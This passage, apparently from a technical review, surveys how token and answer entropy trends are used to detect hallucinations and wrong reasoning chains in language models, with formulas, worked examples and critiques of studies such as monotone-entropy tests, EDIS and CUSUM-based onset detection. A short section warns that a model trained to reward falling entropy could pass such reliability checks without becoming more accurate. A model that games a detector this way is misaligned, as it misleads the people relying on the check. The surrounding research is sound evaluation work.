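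Yang and colleagues sampled 50 answers per prompt from Llama 2 and Llama 3 models and calculated the branching factor for every five tokens. In exam questions, news articles and stories, it usually fell as the answer went on, which means the models became more certain on average, though not at every token. It fell even when the prompt was a string of random characters. The researchers didn't check whether the answers were true, so this is the normal trend for generated text in general, not for accurate text specifically.

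Confidence has less room to change in chat models than in base models. Near the start of an answer, the branching factor can be 12 in a base model and 1.2 in its chat version, which correspond to entropies of 2.48 and 0.18. A slope that is normal for one would therefore be unusual for the other.

To find the cause of the drift, Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of a text with random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped at the replacement and then fell again, in both base and chat models. They concluded that models become more certain because they predict each token from a growing stretch of their own text. Unexpected information also interrupts the drift. The branching factor was higher after a mid-task message that part of the plan had failed than after one reporting normal progress. A drop in confidence can therefore be a sensible response to bad news.

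Confidence also rises over the course of a sentence, and so does the hallucination rate. In the biographies that Yeh and colleagues studied, the rate was 9% in the first six words, 25% in the middle and 36% in the last six words. Yet the scoring models were least confident about the opening words. A fixed cut-off on confidence therefore raised more false alarms early in the sentence and missed more hallucinations late in it.

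Some detectors don't account for this drift. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) compares an answer's token entropies with a reference distribution from sound answers. For answers of a given length, it treats those entropies as independent draws from one distribution, which isn't strictly true by the paper's own account. If entropy normally falls with position, the same value could be ordinary at token 5 and suspicious at token 100.

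The direction of the average difference can change between studies. Yeom and colleagues found higher entropy in false sentences, but Deng and colleagues found higher entropy in correct answers, at every stage of the reasoning. The hallucinated answers in the second study also had longer runs of low entropy, averaging 21.4 tokens against 17.6. In that setting, a detector that treated low average confidence as a warning sign would, on average, rate correct answers as more suspect than hallucinated ones.

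### What a dip does to variance and slope

Suppose confidence is constant except for one token, where it is lower by *d*. Over a window of *n* tokens, the standard deviation is

s = d √(n − 1) / n

which is close to d / √n for long windows. If the low token is the newest one in the window, the least-squares slope is

b = −6d / (n(n + 1))

The slope therefore shrinks much faster than the standard deviation as the window grows. The table uses a dip of 0.5.

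| Window | Standard deviation | Slope per token at the onset |
|---|---|---|
| 8 tokens | 0.165 | −0.042 |
| 40 tokens | 0.078 | −0.0018 |
| 120 tokens | 0.045 | −0.0002 |

The slope also changes sign soon after the onset. As new tokens arrive, the dip moves toward the beginning of the window, and the line fitted to the confidences tilts upward. In an eight-token window this happens four tokens after the onset, when a span of median length in Snel and Oh's data is still going, so the detector would measure rising confidence in the middle of a false passage. The standard deviation stays at 0.165 until the dip leaves the window. That gives a detector more time to detect the dip, but the value is the same whether the dip came just now or seven tokens ago.

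Measurements of later tokens give little reason to expect confidence to stay low for a whole false passage. If it did, long windows would work much better. With confidence 0.5 lower across an 11-token span than in the rest of the window, the standard deviation would be 0.22 in a 40-token window and 0.14 in a 120-token window, about three times the values for a single-token dip.

Normal drift in confidence makes the slope over a whole answer even harder to interpret. If confidence rises evenly from 0.80 to 0.90 over 120 tokens, the slope is about +0.0008 per token. If a hallucination begins at the last token and confidence dips by 0.5 there, the slope falls by only about 0.0002 and stays positive. A detector could subtract the average confidence at each position in answers without hallucinations, but it would need separate averages for different models and kinds of text.

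The drift hardly matters over short windows, and a dip stands out clearly. The simplest way to catch one is to take the lowest confidence or the highest entropy in a short stretch. The entropy baseline in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) scores a span by its highest token entropy, so the predictable rest of a name doesn't dilute a spike on its first token. But the maximum, like short-window variance and slope, is just as high for a true name that was equally hard to predict.

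## Confidence trends across the steps of a reasoning chain

A chain of reasoning can go wrong over several sentences without a sharp dip in confidence at any one word, so researchers track confidence from one step to the next. They also usually try to predict a wrong final answer rather than a hallucinated step. A program can check the answer to a math problem against an answer key, whereas Lu and colleagues needed Claude 4.5 to label every step. But the final answer doesn't show where errors occurred, since a chain may recover from a false step or go wrong only in its last line.

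Researchers measure the trend in either token entropy or answer entropy. Token entropy takes little extra computation to measure, but it also rises when the model chooses between two ways of saying the same thing. To measure answer entropy, a program has the model finish the solution several times from the same point and compares the final answers. Differences in wording don't affect the result, and the program doesn't need token probabilities. But the model has to generate much more text, and the program must be able to restart it partway through its reasoning.

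### Answer entropy after each step

In *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, Zhao (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write one solution to each problem at temperature 0.1. A program split the solution into steps, mainly at markers such as "Step 2:". From the end of each step, the model wrote five completions at temperature 0.7, each up to 150 tokens long, and the program took the final number in each completion as its answer. If p(a) is the share of completions that give answer a, the answer entropy after step k is

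Hₖ = −Σ p(a) ln p(a)

The entropy of five answers can take only seven values, including 0 if all five agree, 0.50 if one differs, 0.67 if they split three to two, and 1.61 if all five differ.

Zhao calls a chain *monotone* if it satisfies this condition at every step:

Hₖ₊₁ ≤ Hₖ + 0.01

Zhao describes a monotone chain as one whose entropy decreases at every step, but the formula only requires that entropy never rise, so a chain whose entropy starts at zero and stays there also counts. The made-up chains below show how this test can give different results from two simpler measures, the total drop (first entropy minus last) and the final entropy.

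| Answer entropy after each step | Monotone? | Total drop | Final entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 1.61, 0.95, 0.50, 0 | Yes | 1.61 | 0 |
| 1.61, 0, 0.50, 0 | No | 1.61 | 0 |
| 1.33, 1.33, 1.33, 1.33 | Yes | 0 | 1.33 |

The first and last chains are both monotone with a total drop of zero, so only the final entropy distinguishes the first, where the model is certain throughout, from the last, where it never converges on one answer.

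Zhao tested the method on GSM8K (1,319 grade-school word problems) and MATH-500 (500 harder math problems). On GSM8K, monotone chains reached the right answer 93.2% of the time and other chains 81.7%. On MATH-500, the figures were 63.7% and 30.4%. About 68% of chains were monotone on GSM8K, but only 27% were on MATH-500. Accuracy also fell steadily as the number of rises increased.

| Rises in answer entropy | Correct on GSM8K | Correct on MATH-500 |
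|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.2% | 63.7% |
| 1 | 86.4% | 43.4% |
| 2 | 72.3% | 24.2% |
| 3 or more | 63.9% | 9.7% |

The total drop in entropy, by contrast, was almost unrelated to correctness in a pilot with 300 GSM8K problems. The rank correlation was −0.06, where 0 means no relationship and ±1 a perfect one. Wrong chains had a slightly larger average drop than correct ones (0.68 against 0.59). Zhao attributes this to chains that converge quickly on a wrong answer. Another likely reason is that entropy can fall far only if it starts high, which it probably does on harder problems.

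Zhao concludes from these results that the shape of the trend predicts correctness but its magnitude doesn't. The evidence about magnitude is thin, because Zhao measured the total drop only in the pilot, and the pilot was unusual. Monotone chains in the pilot were 21.9 percentage points more accurate than the rest, but three further runs with different random seeds gave gaps of 8.3, 13.8 and 5.2 points. The model also solved only 63% of the pilot problems, a random sample from a test set on which it solved about 90% in the full run. That difference is too large to be due to chance, so something else about the setup probably changed.

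Some of the early entropies may also be too high. The pilot solutions averaged 235 tokens, so a 150-token completion that started after the first step could end before it reached the final answer. The program would then record an intermediate number instead, which would make the completions seem to disagree more than they did and directly affect the total drop.

Zhao's monotone test uses about 1,500 tokens per problem. A simpler alternative is to write three full solutions, which took 831 tokens on average, and trust the answer when they agree. When each method kept the 74% of pilot problems it ranked as most reliable, 70.6% of the answers were correct with three-way agreement and 68.8% with the monotone test. Unlike voting on finished solutions, the monotone test shows the step at which the completions began to disagree.

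Zhao also tracked token confidence in the pilot and found that it matched accuracy less well at later steps. The gap between confidence and accuracy, averaged over groups of answers with similar confidence, grew from 0.19 at the first step to 0.31 at the eighth. This growth probably doesn't reflect a trend in confidence, since the score Zhao derived from token probabilities stayed near 0.81. Only a few dozen of the 300 chains had an eighth step, and if about half of those were wrong, the gap would be 0.31 without any change in confidence.

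### A reproduction with four models

Cochran (2026) repeated the experiment in *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, after publicly registering the hypotheses and the criteria for success. The study ran all of GSM8K and MATH-500 on four models: the same Qwen model, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the reasoning of the larger DeepSeek-R1 (a method called distillation).

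Monotone chains were more accurate than non-monotone ones in the three standard models, Qwen, Mistral and Llama, on both GSM8K and MATH-500. For Qwen, the gap was 9.6 points on GSM8K and 27.5 points on MATH-500, close to Zhao's 11.5 and 33.3. More rises went with lower accuracy in all four models on both sets of problems.

The claim about magnitude held only in part. Qwen's total drop correlated with correctness at −0.02 on GSM8K, which agrees with the pilot, but at 0.41 on MATH-500. Of the eight combinations of model and problem set, only Qwen and Mistral on GSM8K met Cochran's criterion for a negligible correlation. As Zhao had found, however, the size of individual rises in entropy had little or no relationship with correctness in any of the eight. The rises were therefore informative only in how often they occurred.

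Cochran then compared the monotone test with other summaries of the same entropies. This comparison wasn't part of the registered plan. The table gives the AUROC for separating correct from incorrect chains.

| Model and problems | Monotone or not | Number of rises | Final entropy | Total drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM8K | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
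| Mistral, GSM8K | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Mistral, MATH-500 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Distilled model, GSM8K | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Distilled model, MATH-500 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

Final entropy beat the monotone test in every row. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because a yes-or-no test can't rank the chains within each group. The number of rises can take more than two values, and final entropy still beat it in seven of the eight rows. The exception was Qwen on GSM8K, the combination Zhao used for the pilot.

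### Trend or end level?

These results suggest that the final answer entropy matters more than how it got there. They also help explain why the total drop worked on one set of problems and not the other. The total drop is the first entropy minus the last, so it should do well wherever the last entropy does, unless differences in the first entropy interfere. On easy problems, many chains probably start with all five completions in agreement. These chains are usually right, but their entropy starts at zero and cannot fall. On hard problems, few chains start that way, and the drop depends mostly on whether the model settles on an answer by the end.

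The monotone test partly measures the level of entropy, because entropy estimates from five completions are noisy. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of giving one answer and a 20% chance of giving another at each of five points in a chain. Although its uncertainty never changes, the measured entropy would rise at least once in about 90% of such chains by chance. With a 99% chance of one answer, this would happen in only about 18% of chains. Monotone chains are therefore often ones where the model was nearly certain most of the way through, which may largely explain why they are more accurate.

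The advantage of final entropy is smaller than it appears in the table. Cochran counted a chain as correct if the most common of its last five answers was correct, and calculated the final entropy from the same five answers. When those answers are split, which one is most common depends partly on chance, so high entropy and a wrong result tend to occur together. Cochran checked this on 100 MATH-500 problems by scoring the answer in the original chain instead. The AUROC of final entropy fell from 0.77 to 0.70, while that of the number of rises stayed at 0.66, so final entropy's lead shrank from 0.11 to 0.04.

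Unfinished solutions could also distort the results. If a token limit cuts off a chain before it reaches an answer, the final entropy stays high and the answer is more likely to be wrong. Cochran's 600-token limit cut off 36% of Qwen's MATH-500 chains. Raising the limit to 1,280 reduced this to 3%, and the correlation between total drop and correctness was at least as strong, so cut-off chains don't explain it. Cochran also generated the main chain at temperature 0.7, while Zhao used 0.1. The higher temperature didn't change the typical length or the share of chains cut off, but it might affect how well the chains converge on an answer.

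An end level is of little use as an early warning, since by definition it isn't available until the end. Zhao found that the first two changes in entropy were enough to recover 76% of the accuracy gap in the pilot. With the same model, Cochran recovered 50% of the gap on GSM8K and 22% on MATH-500. On the harder problems, most of the information came later in the chain. (Methods that stop low-confidence chains early use other signals.)

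### Reasoning models and long chains

The monotone test nearly stopped working on the distilled model. Only 17 of its 1,319 GSM8K chains and 3 of its 500 MATH-500 chains were monotone, about 1% in total. A detector that treated any rise as a warning would flag almost every chain.

Length is one likely cause, because the distilled model writes long, loosely structured chains and each additional step is another chance for the entropy to rise. Even in Zhao's pilot, 81% of chains with three steps or fewer were monotone, compared with 65% of those with six or more. But after adjusting for length, Cochran still found a significant link between monotone chains and correct answers in six of the eight combinations.

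The final entropy of the distilled model's chains reached an AUROC of about 0.8, the highest in the study, but this may be partly because it detected which chains had been cut off by the token limit. In a sample of 50 MATH-500 problems, the 600-token limit cut off 58% of the model's chains, and 22% were still unfinished at 4,096 tokens. Cochran tested how a higher limit affected Qwen's correlations but not the distilled model's.

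The same reasoning can also give a different confidence trend if its formatting changes how the text is divided into steps. Cochran's prompt told models to put each step on its own line, but the program split solutions at blank lines. Mistral often followed the instruction literally, so its whole solution counted as a single step. The study had to exclude 14% of Mistral's GSM8K problems for this reason, compared with 2% of Qwen's.

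### Spikes in token entropy

Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *EDIS*, looked for instability in token entropy, which doesn't require extra completions. EDIS stands for Entropy Dynamics Instability Score. It combines two kinds of entropy spike with the variance of token entropy over the response:

- A *burst spike* occurs when entropy is higher than it was a fixed number of tokens earlier by more than a set threshold. It is meant to detect growing confusion.
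- A *peak-valley spike* occurs when entropy is above its lowest earlier value by more than a set threshold. It is meant to detect false confidence followed by new doubt.

The score is

EDIS = ½ (burst spikes + peak-valley spikes) × (1 + variance of token entropy)

A high EDIS indicates an unstable response. Zhu and colleagues calculated EDIS for 26,356 math solutions that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B generated at three temperatures. It separated correct from incorrect solutions with an AUROC of 0.80, versus 0.67 for mean token entropy. Of the 10% of solutions with the lowest EDIS, 91% were correct, compared with 61% of the 10% with the lowest mean entropy.

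Zhu and colleagues conclude that how confidence changes is more informative than its average. But the formula doesn't isolate change very well. Suppose every token has an entropy of 0.1 except one in the middle with 1.5, and both thresholds are 1. That token counts as one burst spike and one peak-valley spike, even though uncertainty never built up over several tokens. Like a slope, a burst spike can come from either a gradual rise or a single hard-to-predict word.

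Another problem is that the half of the score that counts peak-valley spikes is, in practice, close to a count of uncertain tokens. Almost any text soon includes a token the model is nearly certain of, such as the second half of a familiar name. The lowest earlier entropy then stays close to zero for the rest of the response, so every later token with high entropy counts as a spike, whether or not entropy has just fallen.

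Counts also grow with response length, and Zhu and colleagues don't divide them by the number of tokens. Mean entropy has no built-in link to length. Part of EDIS's lead may therefore come from wrong solutions being longer. In Zhao's pilot, ranking chains from shortest to longest did about as well as the monotone test on a measure that averages the error rate as the detector accepts more answers. A fairer comparison for EDIS would include response length and the number of high-entropy tokens as baselines.

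The AUROC also pools solutions to easy and hard problems and solutions written at different temperatures, so it could partly reflect problem difficulty or text garbled by high temperature. Choosing among solutions to the same problem at the same temperature gives better evidence. When Zhu and colleagues kept the eight solutions with the lowest EDIS out of 128 per problem, average accuracy rose from 29.9% to 54.5%. A larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, improved from 40.9% to 61.9%. Qwen3-4B-Instruct started out more accurate and improved only from 58.8% to 62.2%.

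In another test, the small model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and a weighted vote among them decided the final answer. Weighting by EDIS, which favors stable solutions, produced 60.6% correct answers, compared with 50.9% for weighting by mean entropy and 46.2% for equal weights. EDIS did worse than mean entropy on one of the four problem sets, AMC23, with 55.8% against 60.8%. Its thresholds also need adjusting for each model.

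### Whether the timing of instability matters

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured change between neighboring tokens more directly in *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*. For each token, they added the entropy of the model's probability distribution to the Jensen–Shannon divergence between that distribution and the one for the previous token. The divergence ranges from 0 for identical distributions to about 0.69 for distributions that don't overlap. The highest sum in a response is its instability score.

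The score predicted wrong answers moderately well. Across six Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, its AUROC ranged from 0.64 to 0.71 on GSM8K and from 0.57 to 0.68 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages.

Almost all of this came from entropy. In a smaller test with Llama 3.2 1B, the AUROC was 0.657 for the combined score, 0.650 for the highest entropy alone, and 0.511 for the largest divergence alone, which is close to guessing. Only about 37 of the 300 answers in that test were correct, so the first two figures are practically the same. The divergence probably adds so little because the likely next words change at almost every token in ordinary text, for example from nouns after "the" to other kinds of words after the noun.

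Chen and colleagues also shuffled the token distributions in each response and recalculated the score. The AUROC only fell from 0.657 to 0.652, so the order of the tokens hardly matters and the score can't be detecting a trend. It mostly detects whether the model was very uncertain at any point, much as the highest token entropy does in an ordinary answer.

The position of the peak may still be informative. In 100 solutions by the same Llama model, accuracy was 46% when the peak fell in the first quarter, 35% in the second quarter, and 14% (2 of 14 solutions) in the second half. Chen and colleagues interpret early instability as something the model can recover from and late instability as more destructive. A similar pattern appeared when they considered only the first 50 tokens, so a lack of remaining space is less likely to explain the result. With so few late peaks, the pattern needs testing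 on far more than 100 solutions.

On ReClor, a set of multiple-choice logic questions, the score had an AUROC of 0.05, so correct answers nearly always looked less stable than wrong ones. The model got only about 8 of the 300 questions right, partly because of the strict answer format, so the exact figure means little. Still, the result illustrates that a detector based on spikes will miss errors that a model makes with steady confidence.

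### When falling entropy means progress

Answer entropy falls whether the model settles on a right answer or a wrong one. Suppose a model gives the correct answer and one wrong answer a probability of 0.5 each. A step that raises either answer to 0.9 and lowers the other to 0.1 reduces the answer entropy from 0.69 to 0.33.

Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026) turn this into a formal condition in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*. For a step that lowers answer entropy, they define its gain as

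gain = ln (probability of the correct answer after the step / probability before it)

The assumption is that the average gain over all such steps is positive. In the example, the good step has a gain of ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 and the bad step ln(0.1/0.5) = −1.61. If every entropy-lowering step were one of these two, at least 74% would have to be good for the assumption to hold. This threshold is well above half because the logarithm gives more weight to a large proportional loss than to a modest gain.

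Testing the assumption directly would take too much computation, so Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues used a related measure. At regular points in each chain, they had the model write 16 completions, then calculated the correlation between answer entropy and the correct answer's negative log probability. A positive correlation means that the correct answer tends to become more likely as the model becomes more certain. They did this for 16 models on four sets of problems. The table gives some of the averages.

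| Model | GSM8K | MATH (algebra) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | −0.32 | −0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, base | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, instruction-tuned | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 0.50 | −0.54 |
| Model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 0.80 | −0.77 |

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues conclude that predicting the next token doesn't by itself tie certainty to correctness, and that later training on correct solutions strengthens the link. Comparing base models with their instruction-tuned versions supports this. So does a more controlled test, in which they trained the base version of Gemma 2 2B on worked GSM8K solutions and the correlation between certainty and correctness rose from negative to positive during training. But the Qwen base models already had strong positive correlations on GSM8K, so knowing whether a model is base or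 instruction-tuned isn't enough to tell whether falling entropy suggests a correct answer.

Difficulty also matters. The distilled model had one of the strongest positive correlations on GSM8K but the most negative on MATH, which is harder. When problems are too hard for a model, it may become more certain of a wrong answer as it reasons. A drop in entropy would then be falsely reassuring on the problems where a warning is most useful.

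This seems to contradict Cochran's finding that low final entropy went with correct answers on MATH-500, even in a distilled model of the same size and origin. But Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues followed each chain over time, while Cochran compared finished chains with one another. Cochran's distilled model solved 23% of the MATH-500 problems within the token limit. If most chains lead to a wrong answer, rising certainty within a chain will usually be certainty about something false, but the few correct chains can still end with lower entropy than the rest.

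### Rewarding falling entropy in training

Two training methods, ETR and ERR+, reward a model when its entropy falls as it reasons. This could make entropy less useful as a warning sign, because a model can also lower its entropy by committing quickly to a wrong answer. Cochran warns that a model trained to produce smoothly falling answer entropy would pass the monotone test without becoming more reliable, but gives no data on the extent of this problem. Zhao leaves the question to future work.

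The closest evidence comes from Zhu and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for 500 steps of reinforcement learning, with rewards based on whether the final answer was correct. In some runs they also used EDIS to give more weight to stable correct solutions and unstable wrong ones. Those runs ended with shorter solutions and about half the token entropy of ordinary training (0.07 to 0.09 instead of 0.16 to 0.18). Wrong solutions had 1.9 to 2.7 times as many entropy spikes as correct ones throughout training, so the signal persisted. However, these runs never rewarded stable wrong answers, which could happen if a developer rewarded falling entropy without checking the answer.

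## Raising an alarm while the text is being written

A detector that raises alarms while a model is writing can decide more reliably if it waits, but waiting lets more of a false passage reach the reader. Statisticians call this problem *quickest change detection*. One of its oldest uses is factory quality control, where a machine goes out of adjustment at an unknown moment and an inspector wants to notice soon without stopping the line unnecessarily.

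Itkin applied this theory to the onset of hallucinations in RAGTruth. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) recommends the same methods for monitoring a deployed model over many requests, to detect changes such as a shift in its hallucination rate after an update.

### The onset as a change point

Itkin treats the transition rates in RAGTruth as fixed probabilities, with a 0.4% chance per token of entering a false span and a 91% chance of staying in one. This gives a two-state Markov chain, in which the chance that the next token is false depends only on whether the current one is.

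The chain fits the labels fairly well. It predicts that 59% of 120-token answers contain no hallucination, compared with 65% in the test set. The difference suggests that hallucinations are concentrated in fewer answers than the chain predicts. Taking earlier labels into account barely improves the fit, since each additional one raised the log-likelihood by less than 0.35%.

A detector's performance is then measured by its detection delay, which is zero if the alarm comes on the first false token, and its *false-alarm budget*, the average number of sound tokens between false alarms. Itkin's main results use a budget of 100 tokens, or a false-alarm rate of 1% per token, which is high enough that most sound answers would set off at least one alarm.

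### Adding up the evidence

The standard method is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. Each token gets a score equal to the logarithm of a ratio: how common its features are in false passages, divided by how common they are in sound text. A score of 2.1 means the features are about eight times as common in false passages, and a score of −0.7 means they are half as common. CUSUM keeps a running total that can't fall below zero:

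Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + scoreₜ)

The alarm goes off when the total reaches a threshold. The table uses six invented scores, and the false passage begins at token 4.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.7 | 1.2 | −1.5 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Running total | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 5.1 |

At token 1 the total would be −0.7, so it stays at zero. Token 2 raises it to 1.2, and token 3 would take it to −0.3, so it goes back to zero. It then climbs to 2.1, 3.5 and 5.1 at tokens 4, 5 and 6. With a threshold of 4.6, the alarm comes at token 6, two tokens after the onset. A threshold of 2 would give an alarm at the onset, but a threshold of 1 would give a false alarm at token 2.

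The floor at zero matters because most text is sound. Without it, 100 sound tokens with an average score of −0.5 would lower the total to −50, and the scores in a false passage would have to offset those 50 points before they could trigger an alarm.

Adding up scores helps most when a change is small but lasting. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the average of noisy data rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after observation 500. The rise is too small to see in a plot, but CUSUM detects it 60 observations later. Halving the threshold would speed up detection but cause a false alarm at observation 112.

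Token confidence mostly doesn't change in this way, since it dips at the first false token and soon recovers. If the scores in the table had been 2.1 at token 4 and −0.2 from then on, the total would have peaked at 2.1 and then fallen without raising an alarm. An older method, the Shewhart chart, uses only the current score. Xie and colleagues note that it gives the best chance of detecting a change at the moment it happens, for a given false-alarm rate. So a detector that uses confidence alone may gain little from CUSUM, because the later tokens add little evidence.

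### The shortest possible delay

In 1971 the statistician Gary Lorden derived a lower limit on the average delay, in the worst case, for any detector that keeps to a false-alarm budget. In Itkin's notation it is

delay ≥ ln γ / D

Here γ is the budget and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average score of a false token when the scores come from the true ratios. A detector with a budget of 100 needs ln 100 ≈ 4.6 units of evidence before it can raise an alarm. Itkin estimates that each false token adds 3.5 units on average, so the limit is 4.6 / 3.5, or about 1.3 tokens.

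This figure is only a rough guide. The formula becomes exact only as false alarms become extremely rare, and one per 100 tokens isn't rare. It also treats each token as independent evidence, but several of the features are running averages that change slowly, so the true limit is probably higher. A different estimate of the divergence, 2.8, gives a limit of 1.6 tokens. The theory also assumes that a change is permanent, but false passages end after about 11 tokens, often before a slow detector has collected enough evidence.

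A false-alarm rate that users might accept would raise the limit only slightly. If at most 5% of sound 120-token answers may trigger an alarm, false alarms have to be about 2,300 tokens apart, and the limit becomes 7.8 / 3.5, or 2.2 tokens. In theory, then, false alarms could be rare and delays short.

### Measured delays

In practice the delays are much longer. Itkin's detectors use 33 features per token. Twenty describe the text, such as whether a word also appears in the source document. Seven come from an entailment model, which estimates whether the source supports each sentence, and six come from a language model's probabilities. The onset study calls these six the generator's log-probabilities, but in the companion study that introduced the features, Itkin took them from TinyLlama, the small outside model.

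The delays therefore don't measure how well confidence works alone. It would probably do worse, since TinyLlama's log-probability had an AUROC of 0.549 in the companion study, compared with 0.641 for the best entailment feature.

The table shows each detector's average delay on the onsets it caught, with the share of onsets it caught in brackets. The linear detector is a logistic regression, and the nonlinear one is a set of decision trees. Both score each token separately. The recurrent network also carries information forward from earlier tokens, and its scores go into a CUSUM.

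| Detector | Budget of 50 | Budget of 100 | Budget of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, per token | 30.7 (35%) | 30.8 (31%) | 35.9 (20%) |
| Nonlinear, per token | 14.4 (38%) | 17.9 (40%) | 21.4 (33%) |
| Recurrent, with CUSUM | 9.0 (19%) | 11.5 (24%) | 13.3 (32%) |
| Theoretical limit | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

At a budget of 100, the recurrent detector was 19.3 tokens faster than the linear one. Itkin attributes 12.9 of those tokens to the better per-token score, 4.5 to adding up the scores with CUSUM, and the remaining 1.9, which is within the noise, to the network's memory. Most of the gain therefore came from scoring individual tokens better rather than from following the trend.

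Even the fastest detector is slow compared with the length of a false passage. In the two-state model, only 34% of false passages are still going 11 tokens after they start, and 5% after 31 tokens. The linear detector's typical alarm therefore comes after the language model has already returned to accurate text.

These averages also leave out the onsets that a detector missed, so a detector that catches only the easy ones looks fast. Itkin also calculated a delay that counts each miss as the number of tokens left in the answer. By that measure, the delays were 56 to 66 tokens.

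A detector can miss an onset by firing too early, too late or not at all. Itkin gives no credit for an onset that comes after a false alarm in the same answer. Under a stricter budget, the recurrent detector raised fewer false alarms, so more answers reached their onset without one. This explains why the table shows it catching more onsets when the budget got stricter.

It also means that even random alarms would catch some onsets. Suppose an answer has 60 tokens before the onset and 60 from the onset on, and an alarm goes off at random on 1% of tokens. It would have a 55% chance of staying silent until the onset and then a 45% chance of going off, so it would catch 25% of onsets, with an average delay of 26 tokens. The linear detector is hardly better, catching 31% with a delay of 30.8 tokens. The recurrent detector catches about as many onsets as the random alarm would but takes less than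 half as long, so it does pick up some signal. The exact comparison depends on where onsets fall in real answers, and Itkin doesn't include a random baseline.

De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, studied a failure other than hallucination, in which a model gets stuck repeating itself until it runs out of tokens. A model repeats itself with high confidence, so they used low average entropy over recent tokens as the warning sign, and they allowed false alarms in 5% of healthy responses. For the open model Apertus 8B, this sign separated looping responses from healthy ones with an AUROC of 0.997. But the median alarm came 536 tokens after the loop had started, and only 11% of alarms came before the loop started, compared with 25% for random alarms.

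Hallucinations may be easier to catch early than repetitive loops, because the model's confidence can drop at the first false token, whereas in a loop it rises only after the text has begun to repeat.

A live detector may also have longer delays than Itkin reported. In the companion study, Itkin computed entailment scores for whole sentences and used each token's relative position in the answer as a feature. If the onset study did the same, its detectors used information from text that a model would not yet have written. A live version would have to wait for the end of the sentence or do without these features.

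### Why recalibration can't shorten the delay

A detector's scores may be too extreme or too cautious. The usual way to recalibrate them is to divide them all by a constant, but this doesn't speed up detection. Halving the six scores in the CUSUM example gives running totals of 0, 0.6, 0, 1.05, 1.75 and 2.55. Keeping the same number of false alarms means halving the threshold too, to 2.3, so the alarm still comes at token 6.

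Itkin derives an approximate formula for how much useful evidence a score supplies per token:

rate = 2m² / σ²

Here m is half the gap between the average scores of false and sound tokens, and σ is the standard deviation of the scores of sound tokens. Dividing every score by a constant divides m and σ by that same constant, so the rate stays the same.

The recurrent detector's measured rate was 0.78 per token, far below the 3.5 that the features seem to contain. Dividing 4.6 by 0.78 gives an expected delay of 5.9 tokens. The observed delay was about twice that, partly because consecutive scores were so similar (a correlation of 0.94) that each new token added little information.

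More flexible recalibration, which can stretch some parts of the scale more than others, raised the rate by only 12%. Penalizing variation in the scores of sound tokens during training didn't help, because the gap between false and sound tokens shrank along with the variation. To add new information, Itkin also had a model answer each question five more times and checked whether the answers contradicted the original. These checks increased the estimated divergence, but the retrained detector was no faster.

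### Sound and false text differ more in spread than in average

CUSUM, as Itkin uses it, detects a shift in the average score. But differences in the features' averages account for only about 0.4 of the estimated 3.5 units of divergence between sound and false text. The rest comes mainly from differences in how widely the features vary.

Suppose a feature averages zero in both kinds of text but has a standard deviation of 1 in sound text and 2 in false text. Adding up its values wouldn't distinguish the two, because high and low values cancel out, but adding up their squares would, because values far from zero are more common in false text. This feature alone would supply 0.81 units of evidence per token, which gives a theoretical limit of 5.7 tokens.

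Itkin built a CUSUM that responds to changes in how the features vary, both individually and together, but the gain was small. At a budget of 100, it caught 6.5 percentage points more onsets than the nonlinear per-token detector (95% confidence interval of 3 to 10 points), at a similar delay. The gain appeared only for answers from open-weight models.

One reason may be that the nonlinear detector already uses some of this information. A difference in spread shows up largely as unusually high or low values, and decision trees can flag both. The estimate of 3.5 also assumes that the features follow bell curves. A CUSUM that Itkin built directly on that assumption took 41 tokens to detect an onset, longer than the linear detector.

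The result also doesn't show that confidence fluctuates more within a single answer when a hallucination begins. The spread here is the variation of 33 features across tokens from many answers, and only six of those features come from token probabilities.

### Stopping weak reasoning chains early

Falling confidence has been more useful for deciding whether to stop a line of reasoning early. A common way to improve accuracy on hard problems is to have a model write hundreds of separate reasoning chains and take a majority vote on the answer, but this uses a huge number of tokens. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeepConf, which drops the chains with low confidence, in some cases before they are finished.

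What they call "token confidence" isn't the probability of the chosen token. They take the *k* most probable tokens at each position and average their negative log-probabilities:

C = −(1/k) Σ ln p

A high value means the model strongly favors one token, because the other candidates then have tiny probabilities, whose negative logarithms are large. With *k* = 4, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 3.46, while four probabilities of 0.25 give 1.39. Like entropy, this *top-k score* doesn't depend on which token the model picks.

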